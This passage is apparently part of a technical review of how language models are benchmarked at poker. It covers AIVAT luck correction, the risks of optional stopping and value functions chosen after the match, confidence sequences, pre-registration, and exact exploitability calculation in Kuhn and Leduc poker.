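An evaluator studying strategic reasoning may still want to separate the two kinds of mistake. One way is to have the harness state the facts in words ("you have a full house, fours over threes") and measure how much the score improves.

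### Measuring a model or its instructions

*PokerSkill* goes much further, using a library of advice written for the model by experienced poker players on the research team. Before each decision, ordinary software reads the cards, assigns the hand to one of 23 classes, identifies which of about 60 betting patterns has occurred, and puts only the relevant advice into the prompt.

The software also gives each hand an attack budget and a defence budget, which limit how much betting the hand can support. In an ordinary raised pot, a pair of the highest card on the board with the best possible side card starts with an attack budget of 3. A bet of around three quarters of the pot uses one unit. When the budget runs out, betting usually disappears from the list of actions the model sees.

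The researchers tested this in April and May 2026 against GTO Wizard AI, with at least 5,000 hands per configuration. Scores are in mbb/hand. The default score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Provost and colleagues.

| Model | Default prompt | With guidance | Improvement and its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 | 75 (33) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 | 124 (53) |
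| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 | 83 (70) |
| No model, rules only | | −132 ± 19 | |

The meaning of the ± is also unclear in this paper. It is one standard error according to the note under the results, but all the paper's confidence intervals are described in an appendix as 95% intervals. One standard error is more plausible because it implies that the guided GPT-5.5's corrected results had a standard deviation of about 1.5 big blinds per hand, close to the lowest figure for a language model in Provost and colleagues' test, 1.6. A 95% interval would imply a standard deviation of less than 0.8.

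On that basis, the improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7. Combining the three tests gives a *p*-value below 0.001, so the guidance almost certainly helps. The comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 is less reliable than the others because its two scores come from different research groups using different harnesses.

The last row is the most informative because it shows how the software did without a language model, taking the first action on its list every time. The rules alone lost 132 mbb/hand, the same as GPT-5.5 on its own. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost 75 mbb/hand less than the rules alone, a difference of 2.6 standard errors, so the model was contributing something. For the two Claude models, the gain over the rules alone could be due to chance.

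The model has more to decide in some hands than in others. In one hand printed in the paper, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs. Before the flop, the prompt included an entry from a table of near-equilibrium play, and GPT-5.5 cited "GTO range table" as its reason for raising. On the flop, the prompt included a single recommended action, a bet of a quarter of the pot, and GPT-5.5 bet slightly more than that. Neither decision provides much evidence about its strategic reasoning.

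Always taking the first action on the list is also a rather weak control. The researchers could have had the software choose at random among the allowed actions, or had a small model choose. If either had scored close to −57, most of the result would come from the rules. The paper acknowledges that it does not separate the rules' contribution from the model's.

The default score (−132) measures how well GPT-5.5 plays on its own, while the guided score (−57) measures how well a system of expert rules plays when GPT-5.5 makes the remaining choices. The guided score is the relevant one for anyone worried about what a determined user could get out of a model, but it is not evidence that the model itself understands poker better than the default score suggests.

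Settings matter as much as instructions. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 bb/100 with extra high reasoning and 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning. That gap of about 40 bb/100 is far larger than the 7.5 bb/100 that GPT-5.5 gained from expert guidance. A score labelled only "GPT-5.4" would therefore be hard to interpret without the reasoning setting.

None of the default scores that *PokerSkill* compares, from −132 mbb/hand for GPT-5.5 to −223 for Claude Opus 4.5, differs significantly from any other. GPT-5.4 scored 18 mbb/hand lower than GPT-5.3, for example, but the standard error of that difference is 48. The paper also calls it a paradox that the scores do not improve steadily with newer models, but without significant differences there is no paradox to explain.

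These scores are for models from spring 2026 and earlier, and developers have released newer ones since. In June 2026, GTO Wizard's leaderboard page still showed "Coming soon" in place of rankings. In August, Li and colleagues analysed 15 configurations that played GTO Wizard AI. They reported how noisy the results were but not who won.

### How many hands the correction saves

Published estimates of AIVAT's benefit in these tests range from 10 to more than 50. Each is a ratio of variances, equal to the number of uncorrected hands that one corrected hand replaces.

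The factor of 10 comes from Burch and colleagues, who measured it in matches between two poker programs with a crude value function. Provost and colleagues repeat it for their own benchmark, as does the company's leaderboard page. *PokerSkill* puts the factor for the same benchmark at about 30, without showing the calculation. Li and colleagues calculated the factor directly from the raw and corrected results of 71,439 hands. Their median over 15 configurations was 54, and the range was 24 to 86.

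For tests against GTO Wizard AI, the measured figure is more reliable than the factor of 10. It is reasonable for it to be higher, because a near-equilibrium program that evaluates each position as it arises should give much better values than the crude function behind the factor of 10. The stacks were also twice as deep, which leaves more luck to remove. By the median figure, 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as about 270,000 uncorrected ones, rather than the 50,000 that a factor of 10 implies.

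The amount of variance AIVAT removes differs between players, because the correction works best for players whose results the value function predicts well. The standard errors in the appendix to Provost and colleagues' paper imply a corrected standard deviation of 2.1 big blinds per hand for GPT-5.3 and 9.2 for GPT-4. A confidence interval of ±4 bb/100 would therefore take about 11,000 hands for GPT-5.3 and 205,000 for GPT-4.

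For the agent that always folds, the correction makes the score noisier. This agent never wins or loses more than one big blind and loses 0.63 on average, so its raw standard deviation can be at most 0.78. The corrected standard deviation is 1.2, assuming the agent also played 5,000 hands. The noise increases because when the agent receives a pair of aces, AIVAT subtracts the large win that a sensible player could expect, even though the agent then folds. The corrected score is still unbiased, as the proof guarantees.

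Evaluators should therefore publish each model's standard deviation before and after correction. A pilot run of a few hundred hands gives a rough idea of how many more to play, but can easily miss the rare large pots that account for much of the variance.

### Running the match

AIVAT corrects for luck within a hand, but not for missing hands or changes in the players during a match. Both problems are more likely with language models than with poker programs.

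Missing hands are probably the most serious of these problems. GPT-5.4 took 636 hours to play its 5,000 hands, or more than seven minutes per hand, so some requests are likely to time out. Models take longest on hard decisions, which often come in large pots. Suppose 1% of hands time out and the model would have lost 10 big blinds more than usual in each of them. Leaving those hands out would raise the model's score by 10 bb/100, enough to move it from the Gemini models' range to the top of the table.

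It is safer to retry a fixed number of times, then apply a fallback action and count the hand. Li and colleagues recommend marking missing records instead of renumbering the rest. Their analysis kept only hands with both a raw and a corrected result, which left between 4,028 and 5,000 per run. If the shortest run started with 5,000 hands, it lost about a fifth of them, and its average is reliable only if they were lost for reasons unrelated to how they played out.

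Illegal actions need a fallback too. When a reply fails its checks, *PokerSkill* takes the most conservative action on the list. This happened in fewer than 0.1% of hands, which is rare enough to ignore unless the model lost very large amounts in them. The always-fold agent loses about 0.5 big blinds more per hand than GPT-5.3, so a fallback that folded 1% of hands before the flop would lower GPT-5.3's result by roughly 0.5 bb/100. Folding later loses more, because the model gives up whatever it has already put in the pot.

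If a model remembers earlier hands, AIVAT stays unbiased even as the model changes its strategy, but the evaluator has to allow for dependence between hands, as in Game Arena's episodes. The way the evaluator schedules the hands also matters. *PokerSkill* ran six hands at a time to finish sooner, which is harmless when the model starts each hand afresh. A model with memory would either build up six separate histories or see the hands in an unpredictable order.

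A provider can also update a model without changing its name. *PokerSkill* gives the months of its experiments and warns that later versions may score differently. Comparing the first and second halves of a match catches only large changes, because the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the whole match. For GPT-5.3, the difference has a standard error of 6 bb/100, so a change of less than 12 bb/100 would usually go unnoticed. It is better to record the exact version identifier with every reply, where the provider supplies one. An evaluator comparing two models should also alternate between them, so that both play under the same conditions.

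The reference opponent can change too. Provost and colleagues plan to keep improving GTO Wizard AI, and the leaderboard page has a column for the AI's version. If a model loses 16 bb/100 in March and its successor loses 18 to a stronger opponent in December, the successor may well be the better player. Comparing them fairly requires having both play the same version, which means either keeping the old opponent available or paying to test the old model again.

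## Preventing a corrected score from misleading

AIVAT gives an unbiased score, but an evaluator can still draw a false conclusion from it by choosing the value function after seeing the results or by stopping the match when the score looks good.

### Choosing the value function after the match

Suppose the river card was the king of spades, one of 44 cards that could have come. An evaluator who already knows this can assign a value of −2 big blinds to the position after that king and 0 to the position after any other card. The average value before the card is then −2/44, or −0.05, so the correction is −0.05 − (−2) = +1.95 big blinds. The correction would still average zero if the river were dealt many times, but the match contains only the deal in which the king came. Most hands of no-limit hold'em soon reach a position that occurs nowhere else in the match, so the evaluator can do this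 in almost every hand and add nearly 2,000 mbb/hand to anyone's score.

Kim and Sandholm showed what happens when an optimiser is free to do this. They took the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against professionals and gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every position that the correction used. The corrected score of a hand is then

score = *b* + Σₕ *cₕ* × *V*(*h*)

where *b* is the base term, *V*(*h*) is the number assigned to position *h*, and the coefficients *cₕ* depend only on known probabilities. They adjusted the numbers in 250 steps to make the variance of the scores as small as possible. All 14 players, Pluribus included, then appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 mbb/hand. The standard error for Pluribus was 25, the same as in the genuine AIVAT analysis. The players can't all have won a zero-sum game. Variance measures only how far the scores lie from one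 another, so nothing in the procedure kept their average near the truth.

In a second test, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the numbers to push a player's *t*-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, as high or as low as possible. A value beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as significant. After ten steps, they had two value functions for each player, one that appeared to show a significant win and another that appeared to show a significant loss. The two *t*-statistics for Pluribus were 93 and −95, and the smallest in magnitude for any player was almost 20.

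Few evaluators would do this deliberately. A more likely mistake is to try several reasonable value functions on the finished match and report the one with the smallest standard error. The damage depends on how much freedom the evaluator has. A neural network trained on the match itself can fit thousands of hands much more closely than a linear function with a few weights.

Kim and Sandholm say the value function must be fixed before the evaluator sees the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. An evaluator with no earlier hands to train on can divide a match of fixed length into parts, as Kim and Sandholm did in another experiment. They scored each tenth of the hands with a value function trained on the other nine tenths, so that no hand influenced its own correction.

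### Giving uncertain hands less weight

A value function is more reliable in some positions than in others. Kim and Sandholm therefore tried counting a hand less when its correction relied on uncertain values. If Var(score) is the uncertainty that the value function passes on to a hand's corrected score, the hand gets a weight of *w* = 1/Var(score), and the match result is

weighted average = Σ (*w* × score) / Σ *w*

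They tested three kinds of value function that give an uncertainty with each prediction. They used the Pluribus hands again and corrected only for the cards. The table shows Pluribus's estimated win rate in mbb/hand, with standard errors in brackets.

| Value function | Plain average | Weighted average | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −25 (99) | −22 (75) | 3 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | −80 (83) | 0 (74) | 80 |
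| Automatic relevance determination | −80 (83) | 0 (74) | 80 |
| No correction | −70 (88) | | |

The paper's headline figure, 43% fewer hands, compares the weighted average with the plain average in the first row, since (75/99)² is about 0.57. But that plain average was noisier than the raw results, and compared with the raw results, the weighted average needed about 27% fewer hands.

Weighting can also bias the result. The bias is approximately Cov(*w*, score) / E[*w*], which is zero only if the weights are uncorrelated with the scores. Suppose a player wins 1 big blind in each of 99 hands and loses 120 in the hundredth, for an average of −0.21. If the last hand gets a tenth of the usual weight because the value function's estimates are uncertain for large pots, the average becomes +0.88.

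Kim and Sandholm argue that all three value functions should be free of this bias, because in theory their uncertainty depends only on the position and not on the result. But their own estimates for two of the three show a bias of 80 mbb/hand, which is about as large as the standard error and turned a loss into an even result. They also think a player could hardly exploit the weighting on purpose. That may be true, but a language model that plays small pots well and large ones badly would benefit from it anyway. The plain average is therefore safer as a main result.

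### Stopping when the score looks good

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true average if the evaluator looks at it once, after a number of hands chosen in advance. Li and colleagues simulated an evaluator who checks it repeatedly instead. They took 71,439 corrected results from matches against GTO Wizard AI and shifted each match's results to average zero. They then drew 2,000 artificial leaderboard entries of up to 5,000 hands from this pool. For each entry, the simulated evaluator checked the interval after every hand from the thirtieth and stopped as soon as it excluded zero.

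No entry had a real advantage or disadvantage, yet 61% ended in a statistically significant result. Half of these false findings came within 59 hands. With a limit of 1,000 hands, the rate was still 51%. Each check of the interval is another chance for it to be wrong, and an evaluator who stops at the first significant result stops when it is wrong. With no limit on the number of hands, an evaluator who kept checking would be certain to get a false significant result eventually.

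The problem also arises outside poker. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models, inspected 200 times. In 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method, at least one ordinary 95% interval for a model's rank was wrong.

Poker leaderboards can encourage this kind of stopping, because entrants who can see their score and choose when to stop will tend to stop when it is high. GTO Wizard, for example, promises hourly updates and real-time rankings by corrected score and number of hands.

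### How a confidence sequence works

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one computed after each hand, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. It therefore remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends them for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, where evaluators also want to stop testing once an estimate is good enough.

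The idea behind them is a bet. Suppose someone asserts that a model's true average is *m*. A gambler who thinks it is higher starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every hand. Each hand multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ × (score − *m*)

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the true average is *m*, this factor averages 1, so the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. Now suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 units. The chance of ever getting there can be at most 1/20, because a higher chance would make the expected wealth more than 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole match at once, so it doesn't matter how often anyone checks.

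A gambler who reaches 20 has therefore produced strong evidence against *m*. A two-sided interval needs a second gambler, who bets that the average is below *m*, and each gambler must then reach 40 to keep the total risk at 5%. At any moment, the confidence sequence consists of all values of *m* against which neither gambler has yet reached 40.

The gambler's wealth must never fall below zero, even after the worst possible hand, and this limits how large λ can be. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the gambler must bet very little per big blind, so the evidence builds slowly even if nearly every hand ends within a few big blinds of the average.

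Li and colleagues use two sequences. The exact one is a refinement of this bet and requires a bound *B* that no score can exceed in either direction. Its half-width after *t* hands can never be less than

4*B* × ln(2/α) / *t*

where α is the permitted error rate, usually 0.05. The approximate one uses the standard deviation observed so far, *s*, and has a half-width of

*s* × √[ 2(*t*ρ² + 1) / (*t*²ρ²) × ln( √(*t*ρ² + 1) / α ) ]

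The setting ρ determines when in the match the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. The approximate sequence needs no bound, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many hands.

Being able to stop at any time requires a wider interval. After 5,000 hands, GPT-5.3's ordinary 95% interval against GTO Wizard AI was ±6.0 bb/100. With Li and colleagues' default setting, the approximate confidence sequence would give ±9.5 bb/100.

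Khosravi and Huo extend the betting idea to rankings. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question, and the leaderboard reports only the orderings that the bets support. All the models must answer the same questions in the same random order, so the method would suit a test of agreement with a solver, such as POKERBENCH's 11,000 situations, but not a round robin.

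### AV-AIVAT step by step

AV-AIVAT (the first two letters stand for "anytime-valid") applies confidence sequences to corrected scores. For each hand, the evaluator goes through the following steps.

1. Fix the value function, using only earlier hands.
2. Before each card or known player's action, record the probability of every outcome and decide whether to correct for it.
3. Finish the hand and calculate its corrected score.
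4. Update the confidence sequence, and stop if the stopping rule says so.
5. Otherwise, retrain the value function if desired, for use from the next hand on.

Li and colleagues can allow retraining between hands because AIVAT's proof only requires the value function to be fixed when the next card is dealt. If the function could also learn from the current hand, it could lower the value of the card that was actually dealt, as in the example of the king of spades. The retrained function must not rescore earlier hands either, because the gamblers' bets are fair only if each score is final before the next hand begins. This requirement also rules out Kim and Sandholm's approach of training on later parts of the match.

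Retraining the value function during a match helps when the initial one is poor. In a Leduc experiment, Li and colleagues started with a value function that assumed the opponent acted at random. The median match took 3,078 hands to reach a precision of ±0.1 chips with that function, 2,280 when it was retrained on past hands, and 1,786 with exact values. Uncorrected results had not reached that precision after 8,192 hands.

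### Testing the 74-fold saving

The title of Li and colleagues' paper describes evaluation that is 74 times cheaper. The figure comes from 15 configurations of the agents in *PokerSkill*, which shares two authors with AV-AIVAT. For each run, Li and colleagues shuffled the hands 200 times and recorded how many hands it took for the approximate sequence to narrow to ±1 big blind per hand. In the median run, uncorrected results took 74 times as many hands as corrected ones.

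An interval of ±1 big blind per hand is ±100 bb/100. In Provost and colleagues' benchmark, the five best configurations finished within 6.2 bb/100 of each other, and the best was 49 bb/100 ahead of an agent that always folds. A test that stopped once its interval narrowed to ±100 bb/100 could not distinguish GPT-5.3 from that agent.

The corrected matches also stopped suspiciously early. No run had more than 5,000 hands, so a 74-fold saving means the corrected results reached the target within about 70 hands. Even at ±0.5 big blinds, the median was 57 hands. By the formula above, the interval can be that narrow after 57 hands only if the observed standard deviation is about 0.75 big blinds. The lowest standard deviation for any language model in Provost and colleagues' test was 1.6 over 5,000 hands. The intervals probably reached the target width before the first very large pot was played.

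This would explain why the approximate sequence was wrong more often than it should have been. Li and colleagues centred each run on zero, drew 1,000 artificial matches from it, and counted how often the sequence ever excluded zero. At a nominal 5% error rate, it did so in 12.4% of matches with corrected scores. The paper's overall figure of 7.1% averages this with the rate for uncorrected scores, which works out at 1.8%. In the simulated leaderboard, the approximate sequence gave 10.4% false positives over 5,000 hands, which is far better than 61% but still about twice the nominal 5%.

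Most of these errors seem to come early, since the error rate was already 8.7% in entries of only 1,000 hands, so raising the minimum above 30 hands should help. Li and colleagues tried something similar in Leduc, where a player can lose at most 13 chips per hand. They chose the minimum and other settings on 400 simulated matches, then tested them on 400 new ones. The sequence was wrong in only 1% to 2% of the new matches. An evaluator could choose settings for no-limit hold'em the same way, using old matches.

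The exact sequence almost never erred, but at ±1 big blind the correction saved it only a factor of 1.37. With a bound of 200 big blinds, its minimum half-width keeps it from reaching ±1 before hand 2,951, however little noise remains. Li and colleagues give a rough rule for the saving at a target half-width of ε:

saving ≈ max(*B*, raw variance / ε) / max(*B*, corrected variance / ε)

This assumes that the same bound *B* applies to both kinds of score. With standard deviations of 16 big blinds before correction and 2.1 after it, the rule gives 1.3 at ±1 big blind, close to the measured value. At ±0.05 big blinds, or ±5 bb/100, it gives about 26. The exact sequence would benefit much more from the correction at the precision evaluators need.

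However, the exact sequence is not yet guaranteed to be exact for no-limit hold'em, because no one has proved a bound on corrected scores in that game. A player cannot win or lose more than a stack of 200 big blinds, but a corrected score could exceed that because the corrections add up over the hand. The largest corrected score in the data was 154 big blinds, which doesn't rule out larger ones. For Leduc, Li and colleagues proved a bound of 117 chips on corrected scores, nine times the bound for raw results.

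### Hands needed for ±5 bb/100

The table shows how many corrected hands it would take to reach a useful precision. It uses the standard deviations implied by Provost and colleagues, their cost per hand, and Li and colleagues' default settings.

| Model | Corrected SD (big blinds) | Hands if fixed in advance | Hands with the approximate sequence | Cost with the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | 2.1 | 7,100 | 20,000 | $4,200 |
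| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | 2.6 | 10,600 | 31,000 | $11,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 | 14,800 | 45,000 | $2,900 |

Choosing ρ for this match length would cut the sequence's figures by about 15% to 20%. The exact sequence would need at least 59,000 hands for any of these models, if a bound of 200 big blinds held.

These figures are for one model's score. Neighbouring models at the top of the table are about 2 bb/100 apart or less. The approximate sequence would need more than 300,000 hands per model to measure the difference between two models like GPT-5.3 to within ±2 bb/100.

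When the evaluator wants a given precision and can estimate the standard deviation beforehand, fixing the number of hands in advance clearly requires less play. A confidence sequence saves hands when the question is simpler, such as whether a model is losing, and the answer may be obvious. GPT-5.4 Nano lost 190 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, and the approximate sequence would typically need about 340 hands to show that it was losing. For GPT-5.3, it would need about 1,700. Provost and colleagues played 5,000 hands with each model.

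### What to register and publish

Readers can't tell from a finished score whether the evaluator chose the value function or the stopping point after the fact. The evaluator can let them check by registering both in a dated public record before the first hand. Most of the items below come from Li and colleagues' release protocol.

| | Register before the first hand | Publish with the result |
|---|---|---|
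| Value function | The exact version, or the schedule and method for retraining it | The function and the date of every update |
| Corrections | Which cards and actions to correct for | The probabilities used for each correction |
| Length | A number of hands, or a stopping rule and the earliest hand at which it applies | The hand at which the match ended, and why |
| Interval | The formula, confidence level, settings and any bound on the scores | The code |
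| Hands | How to treat timeouts and illegal actions | Every raw and corrected result in order, with gaps marked |
| Comparisons | The models and the score that will decide between them | All other comparisons, labelled as unplanned |

Anyone who has the stopping rule and the corrected scores in the order the hands were played can recalculate the interval at the point where the match ended, without playing another hand. Li and colleagues did this for the 1,227 false findings in their simulation. Replacing the ordinary interval with the approximate sequence at the same hand eliminated all but one.

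They also recorded their departures from the plan. In one Leduc experiment, some corrected scores exceeded the registered bound of 13 chips. They raised the bound to 22 after looking at the data, labelled that result descriptive only, and later repeated the experiment with the proven bound of 117.

The register should list every run, including abandoned ones. A confidence sequence protects against stopping a match when the score looks good, but not against playing five matches and publishing the best. If GPT-5.3 played five 5,000-hand matches, its best score would average about 3.5 bb/100 above its true win rate, which is more than the gap between first and third place in Provost and colleagues' table.

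### What outsiders cannot recheck

GTO Wizard runs the opponent program, calculates the corrections and hosts the leaderboard. According to Provost and colleagues, its service reports the number of hands, the chips won, the corrected score and its standard deviation, and totals for each part of the correction. Li and colleagues also had the raw and corrected result of each hand. Outsiders can use these figures to recalculate a confidence interval, but they can't recalculate a correction without the probabilities with which the program acted and the values it assigned to positions.

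One available check is whether the corrections average zero, as they should. Across the 15 language model configurations in Provost and colleagues' appendix, the corrected scores average 2.5 bb/100 higher than the raw ones, with a standard error of 6.6. That difference is consistent with zero, so it shows no sign of bias. But the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +17 bb/100, so a bias of 10 could easily go undetected. Detecting a bias of 2 bb/100 would take around 2.5 million hands.

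Outsiders cannot check that the probabilities used in the corrections are the ones the program played with, that the company fixed the value function before each match, or that every model faced the same version of the opponent. Even without dishonesty, a programming error in any of these could shift every score on the leaderboard.

The company could reduce the need for trust without revealing its program. Before the matches begin, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each version, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An independent auditor with access to the logs could then confirm which version played. The auditor could also check the program's stated probabilities, since actions assigned a probability of 30% should have occurred about 30% of the time.

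Evaluators can also have the model play a second match against a program whose code and value function are public, so that anyone can repeat the whole calculation. The open program may be weaker than GTO Wizard AI, and a model might beat it by exploiting mistakes that a stronger opponent wouldn't make, so the second score would supplement the first rather than replace it.

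## Computing exploitability exactly in small games

Even a precise corrected score only describes play against one opponent, while exploitability describes how an agent does against the worst-case opponent. In games as small as Kuhn and Leduc poker, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly from the agent's strategy. With a language model, determining that strategy is harder than doing the calculation.

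### Exploitability and NashConv

Caen and colleagues define the exploitability of a strategy σ as

exploitability(σ) = adversary's average with the best response to σ − adversary's average at equilibrium

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average at equilibrium. If an adversary in that seat can win at most 1/18 of a chip per hand from some agent, the agent's exploitability is 1/18 − (−1/18) = 1/9 of a chip per hand.

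An agent has a separate strategy for each seat, and each strategy has its own exploitability. *NashConv* is the sum of the two, which is the total that both players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other kept the same strategy. OpenSpiel, a software library of games, reports NashConv, and Caen and colleagues halve it to get the average loss per hand when players alternate seats. An agent that is exploitable by 1/9 in one seat and unexploitable in the other has a NashConv of 1/9 and a per-player figure of 1/18. Evaluators should state which figure they report.

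### Finding the best response

A walk through the game tree, the diagram of everything that can happen in a hand, finds the best counter-strategy directly. Trying every possible counter-strategy is infeasible even in Leduc, which has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies, according to Bowling and colleagues. The walk goes through the adversary's private cards one at a time and keeps a weight *w*[*i*] for every card *i* that the agent might hold.

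```
best(position, w):
    if the hand is over:
        return Σᵢ w[i] × adversary's result against card i
    if the agent acts:
        return Σₐ best(position + a, with each w[i] × P(a | i))
    if the adversary acts:
        return the largest best(position + a, w) over all actions a
```

In Leduc, the walk also adds up the results over the possible public cards, weighted by their probabilities.

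Suppose the adversary acts first with a queen, and the agent never bluffs. The agent is equally likely to hold a jack or a king, so each weight starts at 1/2. If the adversary checks, the agent bets only with the king. After that bet, the jack's weight is 0 and the king's is still 1/2, so folding is worth −1/2 and calling is worth −1, and the adversary folds. If the agent checks, it must have the jack, which adds 1/2. Checking is therefore worth −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Betting is worth 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, because the agent folds the jack and calls with the king. The adversary's best play is therefore to check and then fold to a bet.

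The adversary has to choose one action for all the cards the agent might hold. A program that lets the adversary choose separately against the jack and the king in effect shows it the agent's card, and would report an exploitability of 7/18 for perfect play from the second seat. Running the code on a known equilibrium, which should score zero, catches this mistake.

### Bluffing at the wrong rate

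*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker. The second player has only one. It calls a bet with every king and a third of its queens, and folds every jack. After a check, it bets every king and a third of its jacks, and checks every queen.

The agent now sits second and follows this strategy, except that it bets the jack with probability *b* after a check. The tree walk gives the adversary's best play and average result with each card.

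| Adversary's card | Best play if *b* < 1/3 | Average | Best play if *b* > 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check, then fold | −1 | Check, then fold | −1 |
| Queen | Check, then fold | −*b* | Check, then call | (*b* − 1)/2 |
| King | Bet | 7/6 | Check, then call | 1 + *b*/2 |
| Mean of the three | | 1/18 − *b*/3 | | *b*/3 − 1/6 |

Subtracting the equilibrium average of −1/18 gives 1/9 − *b*/3 on the left and *b*/3 − 1/9 on the right. A single formula covers both:

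exploitability = |*b* − 1/3| / 3 chips per hand

An agent that never bluffs is exploitable by 1/9 of a chip per hand, and one that always bluffs by 2/9. The adversary saves chips against the agent that never bluffs by folding every queen to a bet. It exploits the agent that always bluffs by calling with the queen and by checking its kings to let the agent bluff into them.

### What an equilibrium opponent misses

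An equilibrium opponent gains nothing from any of these errors. When the opponent acts first in Kuhn poker, it has a range of equilibrium strategies. It can bet the jack with any probability α from 0 to 1/3, as long as it bets the king with probability 3α and, after checking a queen, calls a bet with probability α + 1/3.

Suppose the agent holds a jack and this opponent has checked. The opponent has a queen with weight 1 or a king with weight 1 − 3α. A bluff against the queen earns the agent an average of −2(α + 1/3) + (2/3 − α) = −3α. Against the king it loses 2. The weighted totals for the agent's two choices are

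- bluffing: −3α − 2(1 − 3α) = 3α − 2
- checking: −1 − (1 − 3α) = 3α − 2

These are equal for every α, so the agent's average result against an equilibrium opponent is the same whether it never bluffs, always bluffs or bluffs a third of the time. Playing more hands or correcting for luck would not distinguish these strategies.

Bluffing at the wrong rate is a frequency error, while calling a bet with the jack, which cannot win, is a value error. The next table compares them for an agent in the second seat, against an equilibrium opponent with α = 1/6 and against a best response.

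| Agent's departure from equilibrium | Extra loss to equilibrium (chips per hand) | Exploitability (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs with the jack | 0 | 0.111 |
| Always bluffs with the jack | 0 | 0.222 |
| Never calls with the queen | 0 | 0.167 |
| Calls with 30% of jacks | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Calls with every jack | 0.083 | 0.278 |

A benchmark with an equilibrium opponent would rank the agent that calls with 30% of its jacks below the agent that always bluffs, even though the agent that always bluffs is more than four times as exploitable.

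Caen and colleagues' experiments show the same effect in Leduc. They built 12 opponents by taking an equilibrium strategy and changing its probabilities only where it mixed between actions, so all the errors were frequency errors. The opponents' exploitability ranged from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand. The equilibrium strategy played 9,000 hands against each opponent and broke even on average. The most exploitable opponent, which raised far too often, lost only 0.018 big blinds per hand to the equilibrium strategy but 0.839 to a program trained to adapt to opponents.

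### Recovering a language model's strategy

The tree walk needs the probability of each action in each information set. The evaluator has to estimate these probabilities for a language model by prompting it many times in each information set and counting its actions. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each seat. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for a variant with three players and 20 cards. The prompt contains the rules, the betting so far, the model's card, the legal actions and an instruction to answer on a single line.

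Each query should start a new conversation, because models that can see their earlier choices stop choosing independently. Foster had six models make ten choices in a row and told them to pick each of two options half the time. When they could see their previous choices, five of the models came close to an even split, but only by switching options 80% to 99% of the time. Counting actions would miss this pattern, yet an opponent could predict most choices by expecting a switch every time. If the model will have a memory in actual play, its history is part of each situation, so even Kuhn poker has far more than 12 situations.

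The first player in Kuhn poker sometimes acts twice in a hand. If the harness keeps one conversation for the whole hand, the model's earlier reasoning can affect its second action. The evaluator should then sample that action from conversations in which the model itself chose to check first.

The wording and language of a prompt can also affect a model's choices. In his matching pennies game, Foster used 12 versions of every prompt, with different letters for the two actions and a different order. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4 chose the one listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the player trying to match. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the total was an even split even though the model did no mixing. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models asked to simulate a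 coin toss gave nearly even results in one language but almost always the same answer in another.

Pooling the wordings can therefore hide a weakness. Suppose a model always bluffs with the jack under one third of the wordings and never under the rest. Its pooled bluffing rate is 1/3, which implies an exploitability of zero. But an adversary who knows the wording can win an extra 2/9 of a chip per hand when the model always bluffs and 1/9 when it never does, for an average of 4/27, or about 0.148 chips per hand. The evaluator should calculate exploitability separately for each wording and then average the results. The pooled figure is appropriate only if the wording varies during play and the adversary cannot tell which one the model received.

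Foster collected 480 replies per situation from the models he could run himself and 120 from the commercial ones. At 480 per situation, Kuhn poker takes 5,760 queries, which would cost about $1,700 if each reply cost 30 cents, the amount *PokerSkill* reports for a whole hand with GPT-5.5. Leduc would take 138,000 queries and cost about $41,000. If the prompt names suits, Leduc would cost over three times as much, since the model might play the jack of hearts differently from the jack of spades. The evaluator can save some queries by skipping situations that the model's own choices never lead to. For example, if the model always bets with the king, what it would do after checking a king doesn't affect its exploitability.

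### Why estimates exaggerate exploitability

Suppose a model bluffs with exactly a third of its jacks, and the evaluator observes 50 of these decisions. The estimated rate has a standard deviation of √(1/3 × 2/3 / 50) = 0.067. It is about as likely to be too high as too low, but exploitability depends on the distance from 1/3 in either direction, so the errors don't cancel. The average distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives

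apparent exploitability ≈ 0.8 × 0.067 / 3 = 0.018 chips per hand

for a player whose true exploitability is zero. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, to 0.006 at 480. It grows with the number of situations. If the evaluator also estimates how often the model calls with a queen, again from 50 observations, the apparent exploitability of a perfect second player rises to about 0.033. Leduc has hundreds of situations in which this can happen.

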